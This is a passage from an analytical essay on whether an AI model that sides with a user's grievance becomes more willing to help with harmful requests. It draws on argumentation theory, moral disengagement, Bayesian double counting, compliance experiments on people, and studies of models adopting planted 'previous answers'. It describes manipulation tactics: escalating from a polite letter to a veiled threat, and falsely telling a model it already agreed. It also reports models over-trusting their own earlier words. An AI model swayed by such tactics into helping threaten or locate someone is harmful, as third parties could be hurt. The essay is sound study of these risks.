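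Mara's assistant is in much the same position as Olga. It tells Mara, "He took your money and then lied about it," but if someone asked how it knew, it could only repeat what she had told it. It would be more accurate to treat the sentence as a concession than as an assertion, however confident it sounds.

Under the rules that Krabbe describes, someone who concedes every premise of an argument, including the unstated ones, must also concede the conclusion. The assistant has conceded premise 1 and would presumably accept 2 and 4. But it has not conceded that frightening the man is permissible redress, so it can decline to write the message without contradicting itself or taking back what it said about the theft.

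The assistant does owe it to Mara to say which premise it rejects. "I'm going on your account that he took the money, but I won't write a threat" would be enough. If it suddenly replied that perhaps he never took the money, she would have reason to feel cheated. Krabbe describes a similar exchange, in which a speaker agrees that a man is trustworthy and starts to doubt him only after hearing the conclusion that follows.

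Retractions are sometimes necessary, though. If Mara mentions that she had already moved half the money to her own account, the assistant should reconsider. Krabbe notes that a person who never retracts anything, even against strong arguments, is hardly a reasonable participant in a discussion. Retracting one claim can also undo others that depend on it. If the assistant had told Mara that she had a strong legal case because her partner stole from her, it would have to revisit that advice too.

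Promising to help would oblige the assistant to do more than agreeing with the complaint does. *Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) distinguishes commitments to act from commitments to a claim. Saying "He wronged you" commits the assistant to a claim, while saying "I'll help you get your money back" commits it to act. Even that promise covers only reasonable ways of getting the money back. Someone who made it to a friend, for example, would not have agreed to burgle a house.

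Mara could also appeal to what the assistant seems to think by saying, "You've agreed with me all along, so you obviously believe he deserves this." Walton calls such unstated positions dark-side commitments, which other people infer from a speaker's words and conduct. The inference can be reasonable, but Mara can check it by asking, and the assistant can say that it doesn't believe he deserves this.

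The user could also escalate gradually, asking for a polite letter, then a firm one, then one that mentions consequences, then one that leaves the recipient to imagine them. Walton describes this tactic as a form of slippery-slope argument, where each step is so close to the last that refusing it looks inconsistent. The assistant can guard against this by comparing each new draft with the first one as well as the previous one.

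The purpose of the conversation also matters. Walton distinguishes several types of dialogue, including the inquiry, where participants try to establish each point firmly enough that nobody will need to withdraw it later. Mara was upset in her first messages, and the assistant accepted her story while comforting her, not through an inquiry. Once she asks for the address, they are deliberating about an act that could harm someone else. Walton traces several fallacies to unnoticed shifts between types of dialogue, and the assistant risks a similar mistake if it treats a sympathetic remark as though an investigation had established it.

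These are rules for reasonable speakers, so we cannot infer from them what people or models actually do. People may feel pressure to act consistently with what they have said even when no rule of argument requires it.

### How a true complaint can excuse a bad act

The argument that an assistant should help a user because the user was wronged is tempting partly because people use the same argument to justify their own actions. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura argues that most people avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. They can still do cruel things if they first come to see the act in a way that prevents the self-condemnation, a process he calls moral disengagement.

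Mara could use several of the methods Bandura lists. She could give the threat a worthy purpose, such as protecting her partner's next victim (moral justification). She could call it "a bit of a scare" (euphemistic labelling), or point out that reading someone's email is nothing compared with stealing their savings (advantageous comparison). She could also say that her partner brought it on himself (attribution of blame).

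Mara could do all this without lying about the theft. Bandura points out that conflicts usually escalate through acts on both sides, and that a person can pick one of the other side's acts and present it as the start. Perhaps her partner emptied the account after she had locked him out of the business. Her complaint would then be true but incomplete, and the assistant would have been mistaken when it told her "you did nothing wrong."

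Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, described something similar among juvenile delinquents. They argued that many delinquents accept society's rules but find reasons why a rule doesn't apply this time. In the technique they call denial of the victim, the offender treats an injury as rightful retaliation, as when a pupil vandalises the property of an unfair teacher or someone steals from a "crooked" shopkeeper. The teacher may really have been unfair. One item on the *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale* tests this kind of reasoning by having respondents judge whether people are blameless for misbehaving at work if their managers mistreat them. The item assumes the mistreatment, so respondents judge only whether it excuses the misbehaviour.

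Sykes and Matza also observe that these excuses stretch defenses the law recognises, such as self-defense and necessity. Being wronged can therefore permit an otherwise forbidden act. If Mara's partner were attacking her, she could use force to stop him. Self-defense generally requires a present danger and a proportionate response, but the theft is over and she has time to go to court.

An endorsement could make disengagement easier by giving Mara's excuse outside support. Bandura cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people were more willing to give what they thought were painful shocks when an authority ordered them to and accepted responsibility. An assistant that says "he brought this on himself" does something much weaker, and people may not regard it as an authority. The theory also concerns people who must live with their own conduct, so it applies more directly to what Mara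 does with the assistant's help than to why a model gives it. Still, it suggests that the assistant could check whether her reason for the request concerns what the act would achieve or only what her partner deserves.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Mara's complaint is evidence about why she wants the address, and some invented numbers show how much it should count. Suppose that 70% of people who make this request have a legitimate purpose, and that people with a legitimate purpose are 1.5 times as likely to tell a story like Mara's as people who intend harm. This figure of 1.5 is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a legitimate purpose by it:

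odds after the complaint = odds before × likelihood ratio = (0.70 / 0.30) × 1.5 = 3.5

Odds of 3.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.78.

Whether that is high enough depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of helping someone with a legitimate purpose and H the harm of helping someone without one. If p is the probability of a legitimate purpose, helping does more good than harm on average when

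p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H)

If the harm is four times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 0.80, and the assistant should withhold the address for now. It might ask Mara why she needs it or suggest a process server.

Now suppose the assistant treats its own earlier "he wronged you" as a second piece of evidence, as strong as the first.

| What the assistant counts | Odds of a legitimate purpose | Probability |
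|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| The request and Mara's complaint | 3.50 | 0.78 |
| The same, plus its own agreement | 5.25 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus a second agreeing reply | 7.88 | 0.89 |

The third row crosses the threshold although Mara has supplied no new information. The assistant wrote its reply on the basis of her complaint, with no separate access to her intentions, so once the complaint is in the calculation the reply should count for nothing:

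P(agreement | complaint, legitimate purpose) = P(agreement | complaint, harmful purpose)

The likelihood ratio for the agreement is therefore 1, and the probability should stay at 0.78. Further sympathetic replies shouldn't raise it either. Checking Mara's bank statements could change it, because the statements would be new evidence.

Language models may be especially prone to this mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so the expert's choice reveals the prize's location. The model then plays without knowing the location and picks a box at random. If it interprets its own choice as it would the expert's, it becomes certain of finding the prize, although its chance is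 one in two.

The correct method is to treat the choice as an intervention, something the model did without knowing the location. In the notation of causal inference, where θ is the location of the prize and a is the box chosen,

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

Making the choice doesn't change the probabilities for the location. The model can still learn from the effects of its choice, such as seeing what is in the box.

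Much of the text a model learns from was written by people who knew something about their subject. A friend who writes "he stole from you" may have met the partner or seen the accounts, so the sentence is some evidence of theft. When Mara's assistant writes the same sentence, it is no further evidence about the partner. Her reply is new evidence, and if she writes "Good, then help me make him pay", the assistant has learned something about her purpose. Ortega and colleagues also show that the error of treating one's own output as evidence disappears when the model can observe the hidden fact, so the risk is greatest when the assistant knows little about what happened. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) extends the point to language models, which can treat text they have already generated as evidence about things they never observed.

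There is some experimental evidence that models give too much weight to their own earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, sometimes after giving it advice supposedly from another model, and either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden.

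The cases without advice come closest to double counting, because the model received no new information about the city. The model's confidence was almost exactly right when the first answer was hidden, but too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was visible. This error is larger than the rise from 0.78 to 0.84 in the example.

In a separate task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with a wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it wasn't simply copying itself. Models can evidently reject an earlier reply when the error is easy to see, but Mara's assistant has no comparable way to check who emptied the account. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rise in confidence in a small test on 200 problems. After a model had reasoned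 and answered once, it became almost certain of its answer when asked again, without becoming more accurate.

A model may also give its earlier conclusion the wrong weight because it no longer takes into account the evidence behind that conclusion. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models evidence about a coin and measured how much new evidence it took to shift their estimates. A record of 64 tosses should carry as much weight as 64 new tosses. It carried the weight of between 20 and 53, depending on the model, and a summary of the same tosses carried the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models did no better than the smallest. But when the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, both formats carried the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses.

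"He wronged you" is an even barer summary because it leaves out that the only evidence was one person's account. If the coin-toss results also apply to grievances, an assistant that restated where the evidence came from before deciding about the address might weigh the complaint more accurately. None of these experiments involved a grievance or a request for help, so they make double counting plausible in Mara's case but don't show that it happens.

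### A grievance is also a motive

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that a complaint makes a legitimate purpose more likely. A complaint may instead make one less likely, because a person who has suffered a serious wrong has a reason to take revenge as well as a reason to sue.

Suppose that a third of the people with a legitimate reason to want a man's address plan to sue him, and 90% of these explain what he did to them. The rest want to send a wedding invitation or return a parcel, and have no grievance to mention. So 30% of people with a legitimate purpose tell a story like Mara's. If 20% of people who intend harm tell one too, the likelihood ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, as before. But if 45% of them do, the ratio is 30/45, or about 0.67, and the complaint lowers the probability of a legitimate purpose from 0.70 to 0.61. Counting the assistant's agreement as a second piece of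 evidence would then lower the probability to 0.51. Double counting exaggerates the complaint's effect in either direction, so it could also make an assistant too suspicious.

Nobody seems to have measured these percentages for real users, and they surely depend on what the user says. A court deadline and a question about how to serve papers suggest a lawsuit, while "I want him to look me in the eye" suggests a confrontation in person. Proof of the theft would strengthen Mara's legal case but might also make her angrier, so the assistant could be right about premise 1 and still have no better idea of what she will do with the address.

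### The case for letting agreement count

The strongest reason to think agreement should lead to help is that agreeing without helping can seem insincere. If a friend told Mara "he robbed you" and then refused to help with anything, she would wonder whether the friend meant it. Krabbe argues that every speech act makes some later behavior more fitting, even when it isn't a promise. He imagines someone who asks which vegetable you would like, hears "endive", and serves rutabaga. The person never promised endive, but there was no point in asking if the answer made no difference.

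Walton discusses a related charge, "You don't practice what you preach!" A man named Smith often tells his wife that family should come before work. During an important business meeting, he learns that his young daughter is ill at day care and needs him, but he wants to stay in the meeting. His wife can fairly ask whether he meant what he said, because his actions suggest different priorities.

The same charge would be fair against an assistant that told Mara her partner had robbed her and then refused all five requests. It would have no good reason to refuse the demand letter, and it should be willing to help her gather records, find a lawyer or report the theft. But the charge doesn't apply to refusing to help with the threat or the break-in, just as Smith's speeches give him a reason to leave the meeting but not to run red lights on the way to the day care center.

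Sometimes the charge of inconsistency is fair because the assistant agreed too readily. If it would not put "he stole the money" in a statement to the clients, it probably shouldn't have said so to Mara without qualification. It can remove the inconsistency by correcting what it said instead of doing what she asks.

Context is a better reason to help more. The assistant can use the details of Mara's story to work out what to put in the demand letter, which claims she can document and whether she has a use for the address that a court would recognise. An assistant that ignored them would be less useful and no safer. Developers also tell their models to take context into account. But these details come from Mara, and they would be just as relevant if the assistant had only said that her situation sounded exhausting.

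The endorsement itself could give the assistant a new responsibility in one case. Suppose Mara accused her partner in front of the clients because the assistant had told her he was certainly guilty, and she now faces a defamation claim. Because the assistant contributed to that problem, it would have a special reason to admit its mistake and help her draft a correction, but no additional reason to help her frighten him.

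## What experiments on people show about agreement and later compliance

People who have agreed to something small are often more willing to agree to something bigger. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by asking strangers for favors, and they still disagree about why it happens. Some of the experiments below begin with an opinion or a short chat instead of a favor, which is closer to an assistant telling Mara that she is in the right. None of them tests whether siding with a victim makes someone more willing to grant a questionable request.

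### Foot-in-the-door

The foot-in-the-door technique is to make a small request first so that a person is more likely to agree to a larger one later. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named it in 1966, after telephoning women in Palo Alto, California, with a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house and listing the products in it. Of the women who had received the earlier call, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22% of those called for the first time.

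Another group of women agreed to answer the soap questions but were never asked them, because the caller said he was only lining up people for the survey. They are more like Mara's assistant, which has said something but not yet done anything. A third of them agreed to the visit, compared with 27.8% of women who had only heard about the organization and its survey. Dolinski (2016) notes in the book-length review *Techniques of Social Influence* that neither figure is significantly higher than the 22%. With only about 40 women per group, the experiment could have missed an effect of saying yes, but carrying out the favor seems to have mattered more.

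Trying to carry out a request, even unsuccessfully, may be enough to make people more likely to agree to a later one. In an experiment by Dolinski, a man asked passers-by for directions to a street that didn't exist. Of these people, 58% then agreed to watch a heavy bag for a woman they met 100 metres further on, compared with 34% of people who hadn't been asked for directions.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* notes that the 52.8% includes women who turned down the soap survey. About a third of those asked did so, and none of them accepted the visit, so the rate among women who went along with the survey was about 79%. Comparing that with 22% would be a mistake, because the women who got only one call include some who would have turned down a survey too. If all of those women would also have refused the visit, the fair comparison is 79% with 33%. An experimenter would make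 the same mistake by comparing the conversations in which a model chose to endorse Mara's complaint with all the others.

In Freedman and Fraser's better-known experiment, one person asked households to sign a petition or display a three-inch sign, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked the same households to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard.

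| Request made two weeks earlier | Agreed to the huge sign |
|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |
| None | 16.7% |

The two petition rows are the most relevant here because signing a petition is closer to stating an opinion than to doing a favor. The safe-driving petition and the one about natural beauty worked equally well. If people had been acting on the opinion they signed, the safe-driving petition should have worked better. With only 19 to 25 households in each group, a real difference could have gone unnoticed, but the result doesn't support the idea that a specific opinion commits people to a matching act.

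These effects are unusually large. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, report that nobody has obtained one of that size again, and that effects in meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, tend to be small. The correlation between receiving the small request and granting the large one is usually estimated at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, but for the small safe-driving sign it works out at 0.59. When Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-visit experiment in 2003, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. By a second round in 2013, people had become less compliant overall.

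### Why one yes might lead to another

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. Daryl Bem later developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that we often work out our attitudes by watching what we do, much as an outsider would. For example, a man might conclude that his wife likes soap operas because she watches them all the time. According to Bem, she may reason about herself in the same way, unless she can find an outside cause for her viewing, such as owning a television with only one channel.

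An outside reason for agreeing, such as payment, should therefore weaken the foot-in-the-door effect, and Miron Zuckerman and colleagues found that it did. They asked people for a five-minute telephone interview and two days later for a 25-minute one. Of those who gave the short interview without payment, 64.3% agreed to the long one, compared with 33.3% of those offered $1.50 for the short one and 45% of those asked only for the long one.

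Other evidence fits the self-perception explanation less well. Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured whether doing a small favor changed people's view of themselves, and then made a larger request. The favor made some people see themselves as more altruistic and made some more likely to comply, but these were not the same people. Dolinski adds that people get dozens of requests every day, granting some and refusing others. For one small favor to shape the answer to a request two weeks later, he argues, the person would have to experience nothing similar in between. He suggests that people draw the conclusion about themselves only when the harder request arrives and they look back for a similar situation.

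Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with each other or with their behavior, and that they change whichever is easiest to change. In the classic 1959 demonstration, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do dull tasks for an hour and then tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 to say so later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students paid $20, presumably because $1 was too little to justify lying.

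Robert Cialdini attributes the effect to a general desire to be, and appear, consistent. Once people take a position, especially in front of others, they feel pressure to act in line with it. Cialdini and colleagues measured how much people valued consistency, then asked them by telephone to fill in a 50-item questionnaire. Among those who valued it highly, 50% agreed when asked directly, and 66% agreed when they had answered three easy questions beforehand. Among the rest, the easy questions made no real difference (71% agreed without them and 68% with them).

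The explanations make different predictions when the first step is only an opinion. Suppose a friend tells Mara, "He robbed you." On Bem's account, the friend may conclude that he is someone who stands up for her, and so become more willing to help. But politeness is an outside reason to comfort someone who is upset, so the effect should be weak unless the friend had some reason to stay neutral.

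If he believes his remark, dissonance theory predicts no discomfort until Mara asks for help and he wants to refuse. He could relieve that discomfort by helping, but also by deciding that her story was less credible than he had thought, or that a decent person can pity a victim without tracking down the thief. Cialdini's account predicts more help, but mainly with requests that seem to follow from what he said. In this account, it also matters that Mara heard him say it.

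### Experiments where the first step is only talk

Agreement itself can raise compliance, even when it has nothing to do with the request. In *Better think before agreeing twice. Mere agreement*, Briers, Pandelaere and colleagues (2010) read people statements chosen so that nearly everyone would agree, then made an unrelated request. Agreeing made people more likely to comply. The researchers suggest that people who keep agreeing with someone come to see that person as similar to themselves, and do more for people who seem similar.

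Researchers tested the effect of agreement on later compliance by trying to weaken it. The effect was weaker when agreeing showed that the two people were different, when somebody else made the request, and when the researchers drew attention to how much the person had been agreeing.

This is the closest work on people to Mara's case, because the person who agrees also receives the later request. If the same thing happened with an AI, the assistant would help Mara more because it had agreed with her, not because "he wronged you" implies anything about the address. The effect would disappear if her brother asked for the address instead. But Briers and colleagues chose statements that were easy to agree with, and taking one person's side in an accusation of theft is much more serious. That might make people even more likely to comply later, or it might make them more cautious.

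In a French experiment that Dolinski describes, a woman stopped men in the street and asked them to take home a 45-question survey about food. With no questions beforehand, 30% accepted. When she first asked eight factual questions about odd jobs that nearly everyone answers with "yes", such as whether they had ever assembled a storage unit, 83% accepted. When the eight questions drew "no" answers, such as whether they had ever installed a solar water heater, 60% accepted.

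Answering questions raised compliance by 30 points, and saying yes instead of no raised it by another 23. Dolinski points out that the experiment had no group that answered questions without saying yes or no, so we can't tell whether saying yes raised compliance or saying no lowered it. The researchers also counted how many men accepted the survey, not how many filled it in.

Storage units have no logical connection with food, so consistency in Cialdini's sense can explain why answering any short survey led people to agree to the long one, but not why people who had answered yes agreed more often than people who had answered no. A salesman who asks "Is it worth living a healthy lifestyle?" before producing his vitamins relies on a connection between the answer and the purchase. Mara would be doing the same if she asked whether theft is wrong, and whether thieves should face consequences,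 before asking for help with the threat. The French experiment did not test questions that were connected to the later request in this way.

Daniel Howard tested a similar technique, which he called foot-in-the-mouth. He had callers ring residents of Dallas, Texas, about a cookie sale to raise money for the hungry. When the caller only described the sale, 10% agreed to a visit from the seller. When the caller first asked how they were feeling and responded to the answer, 25% agreed. Saying "I hope you're feeling well" without waiting for a reply did not raise the rate. Howard concluded that people who have said they are fine feel obliged to help people who aren't.

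If Howard were right, a speaker's own words could create an obligation to help, and an assistant's "he robbed you" might do so too. Polish researchers tested this by asking people how they were before making a request. Poles, unlike Americans, tend to complain when asked this, so on Howard's account the question should often fail to raise compliance in Poland. In a Wrocław dormitory, Magda Nawrat asked students to give their contact details for a collection for a children's home. Agreement was 27.5% among students who heard only the request and 62.5% among the 40 who were first asked how they were, although only 15 of those 40 said they were well. Those 15 complied no more often than the other 25. The same held when an experimenter sold Indian incense on the street, where 5 of the 21 women who said they felt good bought some, as did 6 of the 29 who didn't. What people said about themselves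 made no difference, and just being drawn into conversation seems to have raised compliance.

Rudak, Nawrat and Dolinski (2001), in *Dialogue Involvement as a Social Influence Technique*, tested the effect of conversation directly. They asked 400 students on a Polish campus for a donation, after either a short conversation or a one-way speech. Of those who heard the speech, 11% gave, compared with 31% of those who had the conversation. The experimenter also stressed to half the students that she was a student too. On average, this raised the share who gave by only about 6 percentage points, whether or not there was a conversation.

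Their explanation is that we mostly hold conversations with people we know, so a conversation triggers the habits we have with acquaintances, including saying yes to requests. The effect has appeared again since. *Dialogue and labeling. Are these helpful in finding volunteers?*, for example, reports it in recruiting people to help in a day room for children. Much of this evidence comes from Polish researchers who have worked together, so tests by other groups would be welcome.

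### The flood experiment

One of these experiments directly varied whether the experimenter agreed with people. Just after a flood had devastated Wrocław, Rudak and colleagues talked with some passers-by about a trivial subject, the yellow color of the new phone booths, and with others about a serious one, how well the clean-up was going. The experimenter listened to the person's opinion, then claimed either to share it or to hold the opposite view. The passers-by were then asked to spend 15 minutes answering questions about the local press.

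| Conversation before the request | Experimenter disagreed | Experimenter agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone booths | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| Flood clean-up | 23.3% | 43.3% |

With no conversation, 20% of people complied. When the conversation was about phone booths, any conversation raised compliance, and agreement made no difference. When it was about the flood, agreement raised compliance by 20 percentage points. A grievance is more like the flood than the phone booths, so this looks like good evidence that agreement about something important raises compliance.

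The flood experiment is weaker evidence for the licensing effect than it looks, because nobody in those conversations acknowledged an opinion without taking a side. The phone-booth conversations provide a rough baseline, since about 36% of people complied after a pleasant, inconsequential exchange. Compliance was 7 points higher than that after agreement about the flood and 13 points lower after disagreement. Judging by the percentages, each group probably had about 60 people, so the 7-point difference could easily be chance. Perhaps disagreeing with people about a disaster makes them less willing to comply, and agreeing with them has very little effect.

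In the flood experiment, the experimenter also agreed with the passer-by and then made a request, whereas Mara's assistant agrees with her and then receives one. If compliance rises because two people feel similar, this difference may hardly matter, since both can feel it. If it rises because speakers stand by their own words, the experiment is weak evidence about Mara's assistant, because the person who voiced agreement wasn't the one deciding whether to help.

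### Moral licensing

Sometimes a good act makes people behave worse afterwards. Psychologists call this moral licensing, which, despite the similar name, is only one possible cause of the licensing effect. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements. Those participants were later more willing to favor a man for a stereotypically male job. They seem to have worried less about looking sexist because they had already shown that they weren't.

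The first step in that experiment was only an opinion, as it is in Mara's case. If people had acted consistently, those who had just rejected sexism would have become more careful to treat women equally, but the effect was the opposite. In another of Monin and Miller's experiments, people with credentials felt freer to voice an unpopular attitude even when their audience didn't know about those credentials, so wanting to manage other people's impressions can't be the whole explanation.

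The average effect is small and may be smaller than first estimated. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) pooled 91 studies and found an effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed this literature to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect shrank to 0.18 or vanished, depending on the method.

Moral licensing predicts that an assistant that has just sided with a victim will behave worse afterward, which it could do in two ways. It should become more willing to help Mara write a cruel, threatening message to her ex-partner, and less willing to do something decent and tedious for her, such as sorting through two years of bank statements. Consistency predicts more help with the bank statements, and perhaps with the threat too if refusing to write it would look like abandoning her. A rise in help with the threat therefore couldn't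 distinguish the two explanations, but a test with both kinds of request could.

| Explanation | After the assistant sides with Mara | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | More help | Other people with grievances get more help too |
| Dissonance | More help, or new doubts about her story | The assistant softens its verdict when it refuses |
| Consistency | More help | Only requests that seem to follow from the verdict gain |
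| Similarity | More help | The gain disappears if her brother asks instead |
| Moral licensing | More help with harmful requests, less with tedious ones | The two kinds of request move in opposite directions |

### Door-in-the-face

Refusing one request can also make people more likely to agree to a later one. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request and, after it is refused, makes a smaller one. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked people to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years, and when they declined, asked them to take a group to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 16.7% of people who were asked only about the zoo. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and found almost the same pattern among 410 people on a Cologne campus, according to *Do social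 psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The effect is much smaller across the wider literature. Jordan, who later tried the technique on language models, cites correlations of 0.07 to 0.15 and an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise 16.7% only to about 23%. The usual explanations are that people return a concession or feel guilty about having refused. Neither explanation involves a wish to be consistent, which on its own would lead people to refuse the second request too.

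### From people to chat models

When people in these experiments refused, it was mostly because they would have had to give up two hours, a view from the window or some money. An assistant loses nothing by looking up an address, and if it refuses, the reason is that the man who lives there might get hurt. An experiment in which a chat makes people more generous with their time is weak evidence about whether it would make them more willing to harm a stranger. Dolinski does mention that totalitarian regimes raise their demands step by step, seldom asking for anything extremely immoral at the start, but that involves a series of acts under pressure, not sympathy followed by a request.

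Another difference is that people keep to what they have said partly because others will remember if they don't. Mara's friend has to face her next week, but a chat model has no reputation with her to protect once the conversation ends, so it should lack this motive. It could still behave the same way, because it learned from text by people who had the motive, and in most of that text someone who says "he robbed you" goes on to take the victim's side.

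A model remembers less than a person does between conversations, but more within one. In Freedman and Fraser's experiment, a first request still affected households two weeks later. A model that starts a new conversation has no record of the old one unless the software supplies it, so without that record an endorsement on Monday can't affect a request on Friday. Within one conversation, the model is much closer than any person to Dolinski's freezer, because nothing happens to it between the endorsement and the request, and its exact words are still in the transcript when Mara asks for the address. If an effect fades in people over days, there would be no reason for it to fade within that conversation.

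One comparison suggests that results from people may not carry over to AI models. A short exchange before a request raised compliance in the Polish experiments, but in Jordan's tests an earlier harmless question lowered it in all nine models.

Some assistants also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If one of them recorded "ex-partner stole from her" after Monday's conversation, the accusation would appear again in Friday's conversation, probably without any indication that Mara was its only source.

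## How far models stand by what they appear to have said

A chat model's earlier words stay in the transcript and may influence what it does next, even though it has no reputation to protect. Most experiments on this concern opinions rather than requests. Researchers present a view as something the model said earlier, then ask for its view again. These experiments can show whether a model gives its own words more weight than other people's, but not whether an assistant that sided with Mara will find her partner's address.

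An endorsement might affect the model's later replies for at least three reasons. The model may tend to stay consistent with its own words, as Cialdini argues people do. It may infer that a user like Mara, who read "he wronged you" and didn't object, probably wants an ally. Or it may continue in the same tone because, in its training text, indignation at someone is usually followed by more indignation, whoever expressed it first.

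These explanations make different predictions. If a model favors its own words, "he wronged you" should make it more willing to help when the sentence appears under the assistant's label than when Mara quotes it from her sister. If the model continues the tone, the sister's sentence should have just as large an effect. Mara's own angry messages may then have already produced most of that effect, leaving little for an endorsement to add. If the model infers what Mara is like, the effect shouldn't extend to anyone else who joins the conversation.

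### Crediting one answer to different speakers

Wang and Koch tested the role of authorship by keeping an answer the same and changing who had supposedly given it. They asked eight models about 78 moral dilemmas that have no agreed solution. In one, a hospital is short of beds, and the model must say whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get care first. The model answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent).

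The researchers first measured how likely the model was to give each of the seven answers, then asked again with an extra line. If the model's usual answer was 5, they might tell it that its previous answer had been 3. In other versions, they attributed the 3 to the user or another AI, or just told the model to consider position 3 carefully. They counted the planted answer as adopted if it became more likely than the model's usual one.

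| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's answer | Another AI's answer | "Consider position 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

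The first three models, which Wang and Koch class as older, adopted the answer in 80% to 100% of trials when told it was their own. The five newer ones did so in 13% to 41% (12% to 42% in a second run with the same wording). But every model adopted an answer more often when it was credited to the model than to another AI. The difference ranged from 5 percentage points in GPT-5.4 to 74 in GPT-4o. A tendency to continue the text can't easily explain it, because the two lines crediting the answer contain the same number and differ by only a few words.

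The comparison between older and newer models is less secure. Wang and Koch describe planting only answers that a model had originally given at least a 0.01% chance. Judging by the numbers of trials, they applied this rule to GPT-4o, which received about two planted answers per dilemma, but not to the four newest models, which received all six. The newest models were therefore tested partly on answers they would almost never give, which are easier to reject. Phi-4 received only two or three answers per dilemma and still adopted just 18% of them, so the rule probably doesn't account for the whole gap. But Phi-4 is hard to classify, because Wang and Koch group it with the newer models here and with the "older or smaller" ones in another of their studies.

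To find out which words mattered, they tried several versions of the line on 20 of the dilemmas. A neutral version mentioned "an earlier response" without saying whose it was. Adding "your" raised adoption from 10% to 36% in Qwen-3.7-Max and from 11% to 24% in GPT-4o, but had little effect on the two GPT-5.4 models. GPT-4o reached 81% when the line also began with "Note that". But this figure comes from 31 trials and the others from 120, so the two sets probably don't cover the same planted answers.

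The line appeared in the user's message, so the model had only the user's word for what it had said. Mara could do the same by writing "You already agreed that he deserves this" when the assistant had agreed only that he took the money. Based on these figures, the trick would often have worked on GPT-4o but would usually fail on a newer model.

Skepticism about such claims might explain why newer models adopted so few of the answers. If so, the results understate how firmly these models stand by a reply that is actually in the transcript. But Huang and Zhang's atypical answers were in the transcript and still had little influence on most models. Models seem to stand by an earlier answer mainly when they would have been likely to give it anyway.

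The last column may matter most for Mara. In all five newer models, telling the model to consider a position changed its answer much more often than telling it that the position was its own. Some models may have taken the request to consider a position as an instruction to give it as their answer. Even so, the result suggests that Mara's requests will influence a newer model more than the assistant's earlier statements will.

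### Real answers and counter-arguments

Kumaran and colleagues used a model's real answers, which appeared in its own turn of the conversation. When another model supposedly disagreed about a city's latitude, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept to their answers more when they could see them. The effect disappeared when the researchers credited the visible answer to another model. So there is evidence, for factual questions as well as moral ones, that models favor their own words and do not just repeat whatever text is in the conversation.

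The same model also gave too much weight to disagreement. Opposing advice lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule justifies when its first answer was hidden, and still by about twice as much when the answer was visible. A model can therefore hold to an answer too firmly and also abandon it too easily when someone objects. If this applies to grievances, Mara's assistant might keep repeating that she was wronged as long as nobody disputes it, then drop the claim after one message from her ex-partner's side.

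Wang and Koch also tested whether models would keep a planted answer after an objection. For each trial in which a model had adopted one, they asked again, repeating the line that credited the answer to the model and adding an argument for the model's usual answer. Seven models kept the planted answer in 26% to 47% of these trials, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. GPT-5.4 adopted about 13% of the answers credited to it and kept roughly 27% of those, so it would both adopt and keep only about 4%.

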